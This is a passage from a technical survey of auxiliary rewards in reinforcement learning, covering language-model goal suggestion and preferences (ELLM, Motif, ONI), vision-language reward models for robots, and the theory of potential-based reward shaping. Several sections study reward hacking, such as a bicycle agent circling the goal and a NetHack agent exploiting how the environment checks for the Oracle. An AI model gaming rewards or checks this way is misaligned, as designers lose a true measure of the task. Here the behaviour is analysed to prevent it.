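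Du and colleagues trained agents in this way without any task reward and counted how many of Crafter's 22 achievements they unlocked per episode. ELLM reached about 6, RND and two other novelty methods stayed below 3, and an agent with a perfect list of sensible goals reached 9. One of the novelty agents earned a reward for any combination of verb and noun that it carried out in the right place, including absurd ones such as drinking a tree. It had an exact check of whether it had achieved a goal, and like ELLM it could earn each reward only once per episode. It still unlocked fewer than half as many achievements as ELLM, so the language model's choice of goals accounts for most of ELLM's lead.

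The suggestions didn't have to be perfect. About 65% were sensible and possible in the game, and about a third of the goals that earned the agent a reward went against common sense.

The experiment made several things easier. The descriptions and captions came from the simulator's internal state, so they were always correct, and the policy received a text description along with the image. Du and colleagues also reduced the wood needed for a table from two pieces to one and strengthened the agent's attacks. They replaced Crafter's all-purpose "do" action with specific ones such as "eat zombie". This adds useless actions for the agent to try, which makes the language model's advice more valuable, but it also means that a suggested goal often corresponds to a single action. Because of these changes, ELLM's six achievements can't be compared with results from the standard game.

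Du and colleagues examined two of these simplifications. They replaced the perfect captioner with one trained on 847 human and 900 synthetic labels. The agent did worse but still fairly well, although the captioner's mistakes often led to rewards the agent had not earned. They also tried ELLM in Housekeep, a simulated house where the agent has to put misplaced objects away by turning, walking, picking up and placing. The language model answered yes-or-no questions about whether an object belonged in a given place. ELLM's agents tidied up more successfully than the novelty agents in three of four rooms, and the gains were largest in the two rooms where the language model's answers were most accurate.

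The pretrained policies were also useful for later Crafter tasks. Training a new agent that took half of its exploratory actions from a pretrained policy worked better than training the pretrained policy further, which worked badly. ELLM was the only method with some success on all seven tasks.

The goals generated by ELLM's language model never included making a wooden pickaxe, which most of the later achievements require. ELLM rewards only the goals its language model generates, so its agent could make the pickaxe only by chance. ELLM also has to query the language model about whatever the agent sees, which takes a lot of compute when training runs for billions of steps.

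### Preferences between events

Klissarov and colleagues avoided both problems by giving the language model an easier task. Their method, Motif, relies on the idea that judging an event is easier than thinking of one, so the language model only reads pairs of messages from NetHack and picks the preferred one in each pair.

To collect messages, Klissarov and colleagues recorded roughly 10,000 episodes by agents at various stages of training on the game's score. They then asked Llama 2, an open language model with 70 billion parameters, which message in each pair was better. The prompt mentioned killing monsters, collecting gold and going down the dungeon as signs of good play, and the model could also answer that neither message was better. A small network $r_\phi$ learned to give each message a number such that the difference between two numbers predicts the language model's choice:

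$$P_\phi[o_1 \succ o_2] = \frac{e^{r_\phi(o_1)}}{e^{r_\phi(o_1)} + e^{r_\phi(o_2)}}.$$

Write $p$ for this probability. Training minimises the pairwise loss, averaged over all the pairs:

$$\text{loss} = \begin{cases} -\log p & \text{if the language model prefers the first message} \\ -\log(1-p) & \text{if it prefers the second} \\ -\tfrac{1}{2}\big(\log p + \log(1-p)\big) & \text{if it prefers neither.} \end{cases}$$

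Suppose the language model prefers "The door opens." to "It's a wall." If the network gives these messages 1.5 and −0.5, it predicts this preference with a probability of 0.88, and the loss is 0.13. If the numbers were swapped, the loss would be 2.13, and training would raise the door message's number and lower the wall message's. When the language model has no preference, the loss is lowest if both messages get the same number.

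Klissarov and colleagues adjust the network's output before the agent receives it:

$$r_{\text{int}}(m) = \mathbb{1}[r_\phi(m) \ge \epsilon] \cdot \frac{r_\phi(m)}{N(m)^{\beta}}.$$

The threshold $\epsilon$ removes rewards for messages with low scores, where the language model's errors would otherwise add noise. $N(m)$ is the number of times the message $m$ has appeared in the current episode. With $\beta = 3$, the second "The door opens." earns an eighth of the first reward and the third a twenty-seventh, so the agent has little to gain from opening and closing the same door. The small network computes all the rewards at this stage, so the agent can train for as long as it needs without further calls to the language model.

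An agent trained only on these rewards achieved a higher NetHack score than one trained on the score itself. Klissarov and colleagues believe this was the first time a deep reinforcement learning agent with only an intrinsic reward had beaten one with the environment's reward on a complex task where rewards are fairly frequent. The agent killed more monsters, gained more experience and lived longer than the score-trained agent. An agent that received both rewards did better still, using its fighting skills to go deeper and collect more gold.

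Two features of the language model's preferences help explain this result. First, the prompt described a high score as desirable, so the preferences roughly matched the goal of scoring well. Second, they rewarded steps that help only later. Opening a door adds nothing to the score, but "The door opens." was among the preferred messages because doors lead to new places. The agent therefore gets a reward as soon as it opens the door, and doesn't have to work out hundreds of steps later that doing so was useful.

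Motif's advantage was greatest where the task reward was hardest to find. Agents with only the task reward never succeeded at reaching the third or fourth dungeon level, and neither did agents with RND added. Motif's agents made substantial progress even without the task reward. On the easier task of reaching the second level, Motif's agents learned faster, but RND's ended with a higher success rate. On the task of finding the Oracle, the agent with both Motif's reward and the task reward succeeded in about 30% of episodes, mostly by exploiting how the environment checks for the Oracle.

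Changing the prompt also changed the agent's style of play. Asking for agents that maximise their gold led to 106% more gold than a prompt without guidance, and asking for combat led to 150% more kills. Asking for descents led to only 17% more descents.

### Learning the reward during play

Motif needs a varied collection of messages before training starts. Zheng, Henaff and colleagues (2024) point out in *Online Intrinsic Rewards for Decision Making Agents from Large Language Model Feedback* that this is a serious limitation. The agents that supplied Motif's messages had trained on NetHack's score for a billion steps. No such agents would exist in an environment with no usable reward, which is where an auxiliary reward is most needed.

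Their system, ONI, learns the reward and the policy at the same time. While the agent plays, it sends new messages to a language model on a separate machine and carries on without waiting for the answers. The agent takes about 30,000 steps per second, so the language model sees only a tiny fraction of them, some 810,000 messages in a run of two billion steps. Zheng and colleagues tried three ways to turn the answers into rewards. The simplest stores each message with the label "helpful" or "unhelpful" and looks it up when it occurs again. Another uses pairwise preferences, as Motif does. The most successful trains a classifier to predict the label, so that the agent can earn rewards for messages the language model hasn't labelled:

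$$r_{\text{int}}(m) = \frac{\mathbb{1}[P_\phi(\text{helpful} \mid m) > \eta]}{N(m)^3}, \qquad r_{\text{total}} = r_{\text{task}} + \beta\, r_{\text{int}}.$$

Here $\beta$ is the weight of the auxiliary reward. It was 0.4 in tasks with sparse rewards, and the threshold $\eta$ was 0.5. If the agent finds a hidden passage and the classifier assigns a probability of 0.97 that the resulting message is helpful, the agent earns 0.4. A second such message in the same episode earns it 0.05. Completing the task earns it 500 on the same scale.

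The classifier version matched Motif on the score and on reaching the third and fourth dungeon levels, and fell behind only on the Oracle task. It didn't need the billion steps of earlier play. When the agents had no task reward, it beat Motif on three of four measures of progress. Looking up stored labels worked nearly as well as the classifier, probably because the same messages keep recurring early in the game. When Zheng and colleagues kept only 1% of the language model's answers, the lookup version did much worse, while the classifier version held up.

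Another of Zheng and colleagues' comparisons suggests that less of this success is due to the language model's understanding of NetHack than Motif's results imply. They built a crude version of ELLM that adds up standard word embeddings for the message and for a fixed goal sentence, and uses the cosine similarity between the two sums as the reward. It came close to Motif and ONI on the main tasks. When they removed the division by the message count, its success rate fell to zero on all three tasks tested. Rough word matching was thus enough to steer the agent towards useful events early in the game, but only when repetition was penalised.

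Word matching failed on instructions that contain a negation. Zheng and colleagues tested it on two opposite goals, collecting gold without killing monsters and killing monsters without collecting gold. The two goals share most of their words, and the resulting agents behaved almost identically. ONI's agents, by contrast, concentrated on gold under the first goal and on fighting under the second. A better language model may not improve the rewards much further, at least in this part of the game. Klissarov and colleagues had found that larger versions of Llama 2 produced better rewards, but when Zheng and colleagues reran Motif with the newer Llama 3.1, the versions with 8 and 70 billion parameters did about equally well.

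### Rewards from images

NetHack prints messages, but a robot's camera doesn't. One way around this is to compare the image with the instruction directly. CLIP, the best-known model for this purpose, converts images and sentences into embeddings that are close together when the sentence fits the image. If $f$ converts the camera image $o_t$ and $h$ the instruction $g$, the reward is

$$r_t = \frac{f(o_t) \cdot h(g)}{\lVert f(o_t) \rVert\, \lVert h(g) \rVert}.$$

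For the instruction "put the red mug in the sink", the score might rise from 0.24 when the mug is on the table to 0.31 when it is in the sink. The method needs no training data from the robot and works with any instruction. But the survey *Progress Reward Modeling for Robotic Learning* (Zhang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) cautions that the score indicates only roughly whether image and sentence belong together and doesn't measure progress, so researchers often have to rescale it, apply a threshold or use its change over time. A single image also doesn't show what happened earlier, so an empty table can mean that the robot has cleared it or that the task hasn't started.

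Newer systems therefore show a VLM a video and ask it about the task. *TOPReward* (2026) asks whether the robot has completed the instruction and uses the probability the model assigns to the answer "true":

$$r_t = P(\text{true} \mid o_{1:t}, g).$$

This probability tends to rise as the robot gets closer to finishing, so it can serve as an estimate of progress even though nobody trained the model to give one.

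Other researchers train a VLM to estimate progress. They usually take a successful recording of $T$ frames and label frame $t$ with $t/T$, so the middle frame counts as half done. During reinforcement learning, the reward can be the estimate itself or the change in it, $\hat{p}_t - \hat{p}_{t-1}$. If the reward is the change, a robot that lifts the mug and raises the estimate from 0.3 to 0.5 gets 0.2, and it loses the same amount if it drops the mug and the estimate falls back to 0.3. Some models, such as VLAC, predict the change directly from the images before and after an action.

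Most robot recordings show successes, so a model trained only on them never has to recognise a failure, a weakness it shares with EAGER's question-answering model. Researchers now create the missing examples by cutting a successful video short, playing part of it backwards so that the robot seems to undo its work, or pairing it with an instruction that the robot doesn't carry out. *Dream2Reward* (2026), whose method learns from successful demonstrations, notes that most recent reward models rely on such constructed examples or on labels, comparisons or real failures.

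### Reward models for robots

*RoboReward* (Lee, Wagenmaker and colleagues, 2026) reports the most detailed test of how accurate these models are. In the test, 22 VLMs rated robots' attempts at tasks from 1 (no success) to 5 (perfect), and their ratings were compared with ones that people had checked. The test used 2,831 videos of 14 types of robot. The best general-purpose model, GPT-5 mini, was off by 0.69 points on average, the larger GPT-5 by 0.81, and Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5, which Google DeepMind trained for robotics, by 0.91. The worst model was off by 1.61. Lee and colleagues' own model, RoboReward 8B, had the lowest error at 0.67, with only eight billion parameters. All the general-purpose models date from 2025 or earlier, so the ranking may not hold for newer ones.

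A model with an average error below one point can still be much less accurate on some robots and settings than on others. GPT-5's error was 0.28 on one collection of videos and 1.37 on another, and RoboReward 8B's was 1.39 on videos of a two-armed robot. The average error therefore may not apply to a new robot.

The manufactured failures greatly reduced the error of the smaller, four-billion-parameter version of Lee and colleagues' model. The error was 0.85 when the training data included both cut-off videos and mismatched instructions, 1.08 without the cut-off videos, and 1.45 without either. The training data always included real failures from one type of robot, but the model learned little from these about other robots.

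Lee and colleagues then used the ratings to train a real robot arm. It began with a policy that could already do a variety of tasks but seldom succeeded at these two, and it practised each for 6,000 steps. The rating at the end of each attempt was the only reward. They tested each resulting policy in 20 trials per task:

| Source of the reward | Average error in rating videos | Success at placing a toy monkey on a towel | Success at opening a drawer |
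|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting policy) | – | 5% | 10% |
| Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5 | 0.91 | 10% | 45% |
| RoboReward 8B | 0.67 | 50% | 80% |
| A person | – | 75% | 90% |

This is strong evidence that a VLM can supply a useful reward outside simulation. The model had seen neither task before, and nobody wrote a reward function or watched the attempts to rate them. The robot went from one success in 20 trials to ten on the monkey task, and from two to sixteen on the drawer task. With so few trials, the remaining gap between RoboReward and a person could be chance (p ≈ 0.19 for the monkey task). The drawer result with Gemini, from two successes in 20 trials to nine, is also a substantial gain, though Lee and colleagues call it a minimal improvement.

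A quarter-point difference in error went with a difference of 35 to 40 percentage points in success. Two tasks can't establish a general rule, but Lee and colleagues found the same pattern across three simulated tasks, where the more accurate a reward model was on recorded videos, the better the policies trained on it performed ($r = 0.83$). A model trained to rate progress led to nearly the same results as the simulator's own reward, whereas a model trained only to distinguish success from failure led to clearly worse ones.

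In BabyAI, EAGER added its bonus to a task reward that a checking program always computed correctly. These robots have no such program to check whether a toy monkey is on a towel, so the VLM's rating replaces the task reward, and nothing else during training can correct its mistakes.

Liang, Korkmaz and colleagues (2026), in *Robometer*, report even larger gains. Their model combines progress estimates with comparisons like Motif's and is trained to minimise

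$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{pref}} + \mathcal{L}_{\text{prog}} + \mathcal{L}_{\text{succ}}.$$

The three terms penalise errors about which of two videos better fulfils the instruction, how far the task has progressed in each frame, and whether it is complete. Failed attempts are hard to label with a percentage of progress, but the comparisons let the model learn from them using only the fact that a successful attempt was better. This made much more data usable, and Liang and colleagues trained on more than a million recordings from 21 types of robot.

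On new scenes from three institutions, Robometer was 32% better than earlier models at telling successful attempts from poor ones. Policies trained with its help succeeded 2.4 to 4.5 times as often as those trained with the best alternative. That range covers several uses of the model, including choosing which recordings a robot should imitate, so it doesn't measure the benefit for reinforcement learning alone. In *Large Reward Models* (2026), a robot told to put a toy giraffe in a bowl at first set it down beside the bowl. After further training guided by a VLM's progress estimates, it put the giraffe inside.

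## When can added rewards leave the goal unchanged?

In *Learning to Drive a Bicycle using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping* (1998), Randløv and Alstrøm trained an agent to ride a simulated bicycle to a goal, with extra rewards to help it learn. Mirchandani and colleagues cite the outcome as a warning because the agent learned to ride in circles around the goal, collecting the extra reward repeatedly.

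A small example shows how circling can pay. Suppose an agent earns 1 for reaching the goal and a bonus of 0.1 whenever it moves from a far cell to a nearer one, while moving back costs nothing. It can then step away and return for as long as the episode lasts, earning 0.1 on every second step. Over 100 steps with a discount factor of 0.99, the bonuses are worth

$$0.1 \times (0.99^{2} + 0.99^{4} + \dots + 0.99^{100}) \approx 3.12.$$

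An agent that goes straight to the goal and arrives at step 10 earns $0.99^{10} \approx 0.90$. More training would not help, because circling has the higher return. A smaller bonus helps only if it is below a threshold, which is about 0.018 in this example. At 0.02, taking one lap before heading for the goal still earns slightly more than going straight there (0.906 against 0.904). The threshold depends on the distance to the goal, and a bonus below it gives the agent little guidance.

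### Paying for changes in a score

Ng, Harada and Russell found a more reliable solution in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations* (1999), which is to charge the agent for moving back. The designer gives every state $s$ a number $\Phi(s)$, its potential, which is usually a rough guess at how promising the state is. For moving from $s$ to $s'$, the agent receives the shaping reward

$$F(s, s') = \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s).$$

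They proved that adding $F$ to the task reward leaves the set of optimal policies unchanged, a property called policy invariance. Forbes, Gupta and colleagues (2024) point out in *Potential-Based Reward Shaping For Intrinsic Motivation* that the original proof covers only tasks that never end or that end in a single absorbing state, which the agent can never leave.

The proof takes a few lines. Number the agent's steps from 0, and let $s_t$ be the state before step $t$. (Numbering them from 1, as in the circling example, multiplies every return by 0.99 and changes no ranking.) Over $N$ steps, the shaping rewards add up to

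$$\begin{aligned}
\sum_{t=0}^{N-1} \gamma^{t}\big[\gamma\,\Phi(s_{t+1}) - \Phi(s_t)\big]
&= \gamma\,\Phi(s_1) - \Phi(s_0) + \gamma^{2}\Phi(s_2) - \gamma\,\Phi(s_1) + \dots \\
&= \gamma^{N}\Phi(s_N) - \Phi(s_0).
\end{aligned}$$

In the discounted sum of the added rewards, each potential between the first and last states is added once and subtracted once, which leaves only $\gamma^{N}\Phi(s_N) - \Phi(s_0)$. The agent doesn't choose its starting state, so subtracting $\Phi(s_0)$ changes the return of every policy by the same amount. If the task never ends and the potentials are bounded, $\gamma^{N}\Phi(s_N)$ shrinks to zero as $N$ grows. The ranking of all policies, including the bad ones, therefore stays the same. This also holds when transitions are random, because the sum doesn't depend on what happens between the first state and the last.

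In the circling example, if the near cell has a potential of 0 and the far cell −0.1, stepping away adds a reward of $0.99 \times (-0.1) - 0 = -0.099$. Stepping back adds 0.1, which is discounted to 0.099 because it comes one step later. The added rewards therefore sum to zero over each lap, and over fifty laps. If the goal also has a potential of 0, going straight there still earns 0.90.

The theorem holds for any potential, however inaccurate. Devlin and Kudenko extended it in 2012 to potentials that change during training. *Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance* (2026) relies on their result to keep improving a potential based on a vision-language model while the agent learns.

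### The potential at the end of an episode

Most tasks in this field end, whether by success, death or a time limit, so the term $\gamma^{N}\Phi(s_N)$ doesn't vanish. The agent can influence it through the state it finishes in.

Suppose a vision-language model supplies the potentials. The goal is worth 1, the agent can reach it at step 10, and the model gives it a potential of 0.5. Falling into a pit beside the goal also ends the episode at step 10, but the model wrongly scores the view from the pit as near-success and gives it a potential of 2. If the starting state has a potential of 0, reaching the goal returns $0.904 \times (1 + 0.5) = 1.36$ and falling into the pit returns $0.904 \times 2 = 1.81$, so the optimal policy is now to jump into the pit.

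Grześ solved this problem in 2017 by setting the potential to zero at the end of every episode, however it ends. The shaping reward for the last step is then $-\Phi(s_{N-1})$, which cancels the potential left over from the previous state. In the example, the returns become 0.90 for the goal and 0 for the pit. LEARN, which rewards the agent for changes in how well its actions match the instruction, needs the same correction. Its matching score has to count as zero on the last step, even if the agent's actions fit the instruction perfectly.

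### Rewards that depend on history

A theorem about states doesn't apply directly to language rewards, because these can depend on what happened earlier in the episode. ELLA gives bonuses for completing simpler instructions, but it rewards "go to the red ball" only once per episode. EAGER turns the instruction into questions and gives no bonus for a question it has already answered. With either method, the agent can stand in the same place with the same objects around it and earn a bonus in one episode but not in another.

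Formally, this is easy to fix by making the agent's whole history part of the state. But then every possible bonus is potential-based. If an agent receives bonuses $F_0, F_1, F_2, \dots$, define the potential before step $t$ as

$$\Phi_t = \sum_{i=0}^{t-1} \gamma^{\,i-t} F_i .$$

This is the total of all bonuses so far, with each one growing by a factor of $1/\gamma$ per step, like a debt with interest. Multiplying $\Phi_{t+1}$ by $\gamma$ gives $\Phi_t + F_t$, so

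$$\gamma\,\Phi_{t+1} - \Phi_t = F_t .$$

The bonus for circling also has this form. Forbes, Gupta and colleagues make the same observation using future bonuses rather than past ones.

When a potential can depend on history, its value at the end of the episode determines whether the added rewards can change the goal. If the potential keeps its accumulated value, the telescoping sum equals the total discounted bonus, and the theorem does not guarantee that the optimal policy stays the same. If the potential is set to zero at the end, a penalty on the last step cancels the discounted value of all the bonuses. The circling agent has collected fifty bonuses of 0.1, or 5 in all, and receives a penalty of 8.53 at step 100. Discounted back to the start, the penalty is 3.12, the same as the discounted value of the bonuses.

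Huang and colleagues overlook this condition in *A Reminder of its Brittleness*. Their Proposition 3.5 concerns an agent that earns rewards for following a list of instructions. They write the reward as

$$F_t = \Phi_t - \frac{\Phi_{t-1}}{\gamma},$$

where $\Phi_t$ now stands for the potential of the agent's state and action at step $t$. They suggest making it proportional to the number of the subgoal the agent has reached. Their proof adds up these rewards over infinitely many steps. Only a term from before the first action remains, and they conclude that the optimal policy stays optimal.

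But if the episode ends after step $N$, the sum also contains $\gamma^{N}\Phi_N$, which is not set to zero. An infinite sum hides this problem because an agent that stayed in its final state forever would receive a penalty of $(1/\gamma - 1)\,\Phi_N$ on every further step, and the discounted penalties would exactly cancel the extra term. In practice, the rewards stop when the episode does, so the term remains.

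In an invented example, the potential is the subgoal number and the task reward is 1. A policy that completes all five subgoals and succeeds at step 200 has a return of $0.134 \times (1 + 5) = 0.80$. A policy that reaches the third subgoal and dies at step 60 has a higher return, $0.547 \times 3 = 1.64$. Huang and colleagues' formal setting doesn't rule this case out, because it allows states that end an episode without success. Setting the potential to zero at the end of each episode would repair the proposition. Their experimental finding that language rewards can slow learning doesn't depend on the proposition.

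### ELLA's neutralisation

ELLA's neutralisation makes the same repayment, but only in successful episodes. Suppose the agent collects a bonus of $\lambda$ at each step in a set $T$ and then succeeds at step $N$, where the task reward is $r_N$. Mirchandani and colleagues want the episode to have the same return as it would without bonuses, so the adjusted final reward $r'_N$ has to satisfy

$$\sum_{t \in T} \gamma^{t}\lambda + \gamma^{N} r'_N = \gamma^{N} r_N .$$

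Dividing by $\gamma^{N}$ and rearranging gives

$$r'_N = r_N - \sum_{t \in T} \gamma^{\,t-N}\lambda .$$

In the red ball task, suppose the agent reaches the ball at step 4, earns 0.25, and succeeds at step 12. ELLA subtracts $0.25 \times 0.99^{-8} = 0.27$ from the final reward of 18.31.

Failed episodes keep their bonuses. Mirchandani and colleagues acknowledge, citing Grześ, that neutralising the bonuses in every episode would also leave the optimal policies unchanged. But every failed episode would then have a total return of zero, and they feared this would slow the agent's learning.

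This choice creates a new danger, since the agent might prefer to fail with many bonuses rather than succeed. Mirchandani and colleagues therefore limit the bonus so that a failed episode always has a lower return than any episode played by an optimal policy. In the worst case, an optimal policy needs all $H$ steps allowed and returns $\gamma^{H} r_H$, where $r_H$ is the reward for succeeding at the last moment. A failed episode can collect each bonus once, so if there are $n$ simple instructions its return is at most $n\lambda$. The condition is therefore

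$$\lambda < \frac{\gamma^{H} r_H}{n}.$$

For the one-room version of this task, $H = 128$, $r_H = 2$ and $n = 36$, so the limit is $0.276 \times 2 / 36 \approx 0.015$. This is tiny compared with a task reward of up to 20. Assuming that an optimal policy always finishes sooner allows a larger bonus, both because the reward for success is then higher and because it is discounted less. Mirchandani and colleagues tested bonuses based on several such assumptions:

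| Most steps an optimal policy is assumed to need | Limit from the formula | Bonus tested | Effect on learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 128 | 0.015 | 0.015 | little |
| 100 | 0.060 | 0.05 | faster |
| 40 | 0.267 | 0.25 | faster |
| none (limit deliberately exceeded) | – | larger values | unstable, with the agent "distracted" from the task |

The bonus that required no assumptions was too small to help much. For most of their experiments, Mirchandani and colleagues used a bonus of 0.25, which is safe only if an optimal policy never needs more than 40 steps. That assumption seems reasonable in a room where the scripted bot needs about 12 steps, but it would be hard to check in a task nobody has solved yet.

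The limit also preserves only the optimal policies, whereas a potential that is zero at the end of every episode preserves the ranking of all policies. An agent that has just begun to succeed may need all 128 steps, which gives a discounted return of 0.55. If it instead collects three bonuses of 0.25, at steps 5, 15 and 25, and then fails, its return is 0.65. Training can therefore favour failures with several bonuses over slow successes for a while.

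Carta and colleagues use the same limit for EAGER, with $n$ as the number of questions. The formula gives their bonus of 2.4 for the one-room task if an optimal policy needs at most 40 steps.

However, they describe neutralisation inconsistently. In the text, they subtract the bonuses only from successful episodes, but in the printed algorithm they subtract them at the end of every episode. Subtracting them every time would leave no bonuses, so they wouldn't need a limit to protect the optimal policies. The limit is essential only if failed episodes keep their bonuses. They probably followed the text, since they set a limit and explain that the shaping reward guides the agent for as long as it keeps failing.

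### When success depends on chance

The limit is based on comparing single episodes, but a policy's return is an average over many. If even the best policy sometimes fails, the limit is not enough to leave the goal unchanged. A simple calculation shows this, though it comes from neither paper and ignores discounting.

Suppose success is worth 1 and neutralisation removes all bonuses from successful episodes. Policy A heads straight for the goal, succeeds half the time and earns nothing when it fails. Policy B makes a detour to collect a bonus of 0.2, which lowers its success rate to 45%. Their average returns are

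$$\begin{aligned}
\text{A:}\quad & 0.50 \times 1 + 0.50 \times 0 = 0.50, \\
\text{B:}\quad & 0.45 \times 1 + 0.55 \times 0.2 = 0.56.
\end{aligned}$$

The worse policy now has the higher return, even though every failure earns less than every success, as the limit requires. For A to have the higher return, the bonus would have to be below $0.05 / 0.55 \approx 0.09$. If B succeeded 49% of the time, the bonus would have to be below 0.02. The closer the success rates, the smaller the bonus has to be, so no fixed bonus keeps the better policy ahead in every task. Neutralising the failed episodes as well would restore the correct returns of 0.50 and 0.45.

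Mirchandani and colleagues' proof, sketched in Appendix F of their paper, avoids this case by assumption. They make the agent's history part of the state, which is harmless. They then consider a state from which the fastest solution takes $k$ steps, and compare completing the task, perhaps with some subtasks along the way, to completing only subtasks. The limit on $\lambda$ guarantees that completing the task has the higher return, so they conclude that a policy that solves the task in $k$ steps exists and is the best one.

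This reasoning is sound when each policy leads to a single known outcome. The definition of the environment allows random transitions, but the proof does not include the probability of success. Carta and colleagues only cite this proof for EAGER, so their guarantee has the same gap.

In BabyAI, actions have predictable effects, but the agent sees only part of each room. It can't know the shortest route to a ball it hasn't seen, so no policy takes $k$ steps in every layout. The gap probably matters little there, since trained agents carry out the one-room instructions 99% of the time and so rarely keep a bonus after failing. In a game such as NetHack, where even good players often die before reaching the goal, the same scheme could easily change which policy is best.

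### Neutralising novelty bonuses

RND and similar novelty bonuses depend on the agent's entire training history, not just on the current episode. Researchers spent years trying to extend potential-based shaping to rewards like these. In 2015, Harutyunyan and colleagues proposed a way to convert arbitrary rewards into potential-based form, using potentials that depend on the action as well as the state, but Behboudian and colleagues later proved that this conversion can change the optimal policy.

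Forbes, Gupta and colleagues returned to repayment at the end of the episode. Their method, potential-based intrinsic motivation (PBIM), pays the bonuses as usual and subtracts them all on the last step:

$$F'_t = \begin{cases} F_t & \text{before the last step} \\ -\sum_{i=0}^{N-2} \gamma^{\,i+1-N} F_i & \text{on the last step, } t = N-1 . \end{cases}$$

Like the history-dependent potential, this method subtracts earlier bonuses, scaled up to offset discounting. It resembles ELLA's neutralisation but also applies to failed episodes. Forbes and colleagues prove that it preserves the optimal policies as long as no bonus depends on what the agent does later, a condition that RND meets. The proof uses expected returns, so it also covers tasks in which success depends on chance.

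Subtracting all the bonuses at once can mislead the agent, though. It receives small positive rewards throughout the episode and then one large penalty, so it may learn that the states it reaches late are bad. In a task that requires exploration, these are often the states it most needs to reach. Forbes and colleagues therefore tested a normalised version as well, which first subtracts the average bonus from each bonus. The rewards are then as often negative as positive, and the final deduction is zero on average.

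They compared the two versions in DoorKey, a small MiniGrid task where the agent must pick up a key, unlock a door and reach a goal within 640 steps. It earned a bonus of $\alpha/n$, where $n$ counts its visits to the same position in the current episode. The table gives the number of training steps until the agent reliably reached the goal, followed by its average episode length afterwards:

| Setting | No bonus | Ordinary bonus | PBIM | Normalised PBIM |
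|---|---|---|---|---|
| $\alpha = 0.005$, $\gamma = 0.99$ | 2.95 million; 35.9 steps | 1.46 million; 37.3 steps | 2.29 million; 37.1 steps | 1.67 million; 36.4 steps |
| $\alpha = 0.02$, $\gamma = 0.995$ | never | 2.88 million; 60.5 steps | never | 1.67 million; 51.8 steps |
| $\alpha = 0.025$, $\gamma = 0.995$ | never | 6.07 million; 62.0 steps | never | 1.26 million; 51.2 steps |

Normalised PBIM worked well, especially when the ordinary bonus was large enough that it often changed the optimal policy. The version without normalisation has the same guarantee, but in two of the three settings its agent did no better than one with no bonus. The exact figures warrant some caution because the reported spread is between 16 parallel copies of the environment rather than separate training runs.

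The results were similar in a small cliff-walking task. Neither the RND agent nor the PBIM agent ever reached the goal, while the normalised PBIM agent matched the agent without a bonus. On a longer cliff, the normalised PBIM agent earned more than the agent without a bonus, but none of the agents settled on a stable solution.

### What invariance does not promise

Policy invariance holds whether or not the potential helps the agent learn. If $\Phi(s)$ is the highest expected return the agent can obtain from state $s$, the expected reward, including shaping, is 0 for the best action and negative for any worse one, so the agent can identify the best action from immediate rewards alone. If the sign of this potential is reversed and the task reward is sparse, each step along the best route earns 0 on average until the agent reaches the goal, while moving away from the goal earns a positive reward.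 The optimal policies are the same in both cases, but an agent that has never reached the goal is unlikely to find one in the second case.

Wiewiora showed that, for a simple potential of this kind, shaping has the same effect as changing the agent's initial estimates of how good its actions are. This can speed up learning, but a bad potential gives the agent wrong estimates that it has to unlearn. *Potential-Based Intrinsic Motivation* (2024), a follow-up to PBIM, therefore limits its protection against reward hacking to an agent "that has converged to an optimal policy".

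*Potential-Based Intrinsic Motivation* also generalises PBIM to a family of methods, generalised reward matching (GRM). GRM lets the designer choose when to subtract each bonus, for instance $D$ steps after adding it, as long as each bonus is eventually subtracted exactly once, scaled up to offset discounting. If $D$ is longer than the episode, the result is PBIM, and if $D$ is zero, the bonus is cancelled immediately. Every potential-based method that preserves optimality can be written in this form.

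Forbes, Wang and colleagues (2025) ran the hardest test of these methods so far in *Action-Dependent Optimality-Preserving Reward Shaping*, applying them to RND's bonus in Montezuma's Revenge. PBIM never earned any points, though they ran it only once per version. The failure is unsurprising because PBIM's deduction grows exponentially with the length of the episode. At a discount factor of 0.99, a bonus of 0.1 from the first step leads to a deduction of 0.36 after 128 steps, but about 2,300 after 1,000. This explains how neutralisation can work in BabyAI and fail completely in a long game.

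GRM did best with a delay of one step, which avoids the explosion but subtracts each bonus almost as soon as the agent receives it. Over ten runs per version, it still earned significantly less than ordinary RND, which isn't guaranteed to leave the goal unchanged.

Forbes and colleagues then developed ADOPS, which adjusts a bonus only when it would change which actions look better than the current policy. If an action is worse than the current policy under the task reward, ADOPS lowers its bonus just enough to keep it worse overall. If the action is at least as good, ADOPS raises its bonus if necessary to keep it at least as good overall. The agent can therefore keep some bonuses permanently, which no method based on repayment allows.

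ADOPS needs estimates of how much task reward each action will lead to, and these are poor early in training. The most successful version therefore phases in the corrections. It beat ordinary RND over 20 runs ($p = 0.038$), which is encouraging but not conclusive, since Forbes and colleagues tested three versions. The proof also assumes that the estimates are accurate and that training settles on a policy that no small change would improve. Finite training doesn't guarantee either condition.

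They also tested policy-invariant explicit shaping (PIES), which Behboudian and colleagues had proposed as a simpler solution. PIES steadily reduces the weight of the bonus to zero, here halfway through training, so that the agent finishes on the task reward alone. The agent did well at first, probably because the falling weight happened to pass through better values than RND's default. Its performance then dropped rapidly as the bonus approached zero and never recovered, even though the agent had exactly the right reward for the whole second half of training.

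## Why do language rewards pay for the wrong behaviour, and what does it cost?

Policy invariance means that the added reward doesn't change which policies are best, but an agent spends most of its training far from the best policy. During that time, a reward for the wrong behaviour can slow its learning or keep it from ever reaching the goal. Language rewards can be wrong in two ways. A false positive is a reward for something the instruction didn't ask for, as when an agent carries a red box to the green key and may earn the reward for carrying the red ball. A false negative occurs when the agent fulfils the instruction but gets no reward.

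Most of the direct evidence on the harm these errors do comes from two papers by Huang, Lipovetzky and Cohn. In 2023, they gave agents simulated rewards with known errors in Montezuma's Revenge. In *Overcoming Reward Model Noise in Instruction-Guided Reinforcement Learning* (2024), they tested trained vision-language models in three environments.

### Partial matches

The 2023 paper treats an instruction as a set of constraints on what the agent does, which states it passes through, and in what order. An agent fulfils the instruction only if it meets all of them. If it meets only some, Huang and colleagues call its behaviour a partial match. Even a short instruction like "cut down the tree" combines an action with an object, so the agent can get one right and the other wrong.

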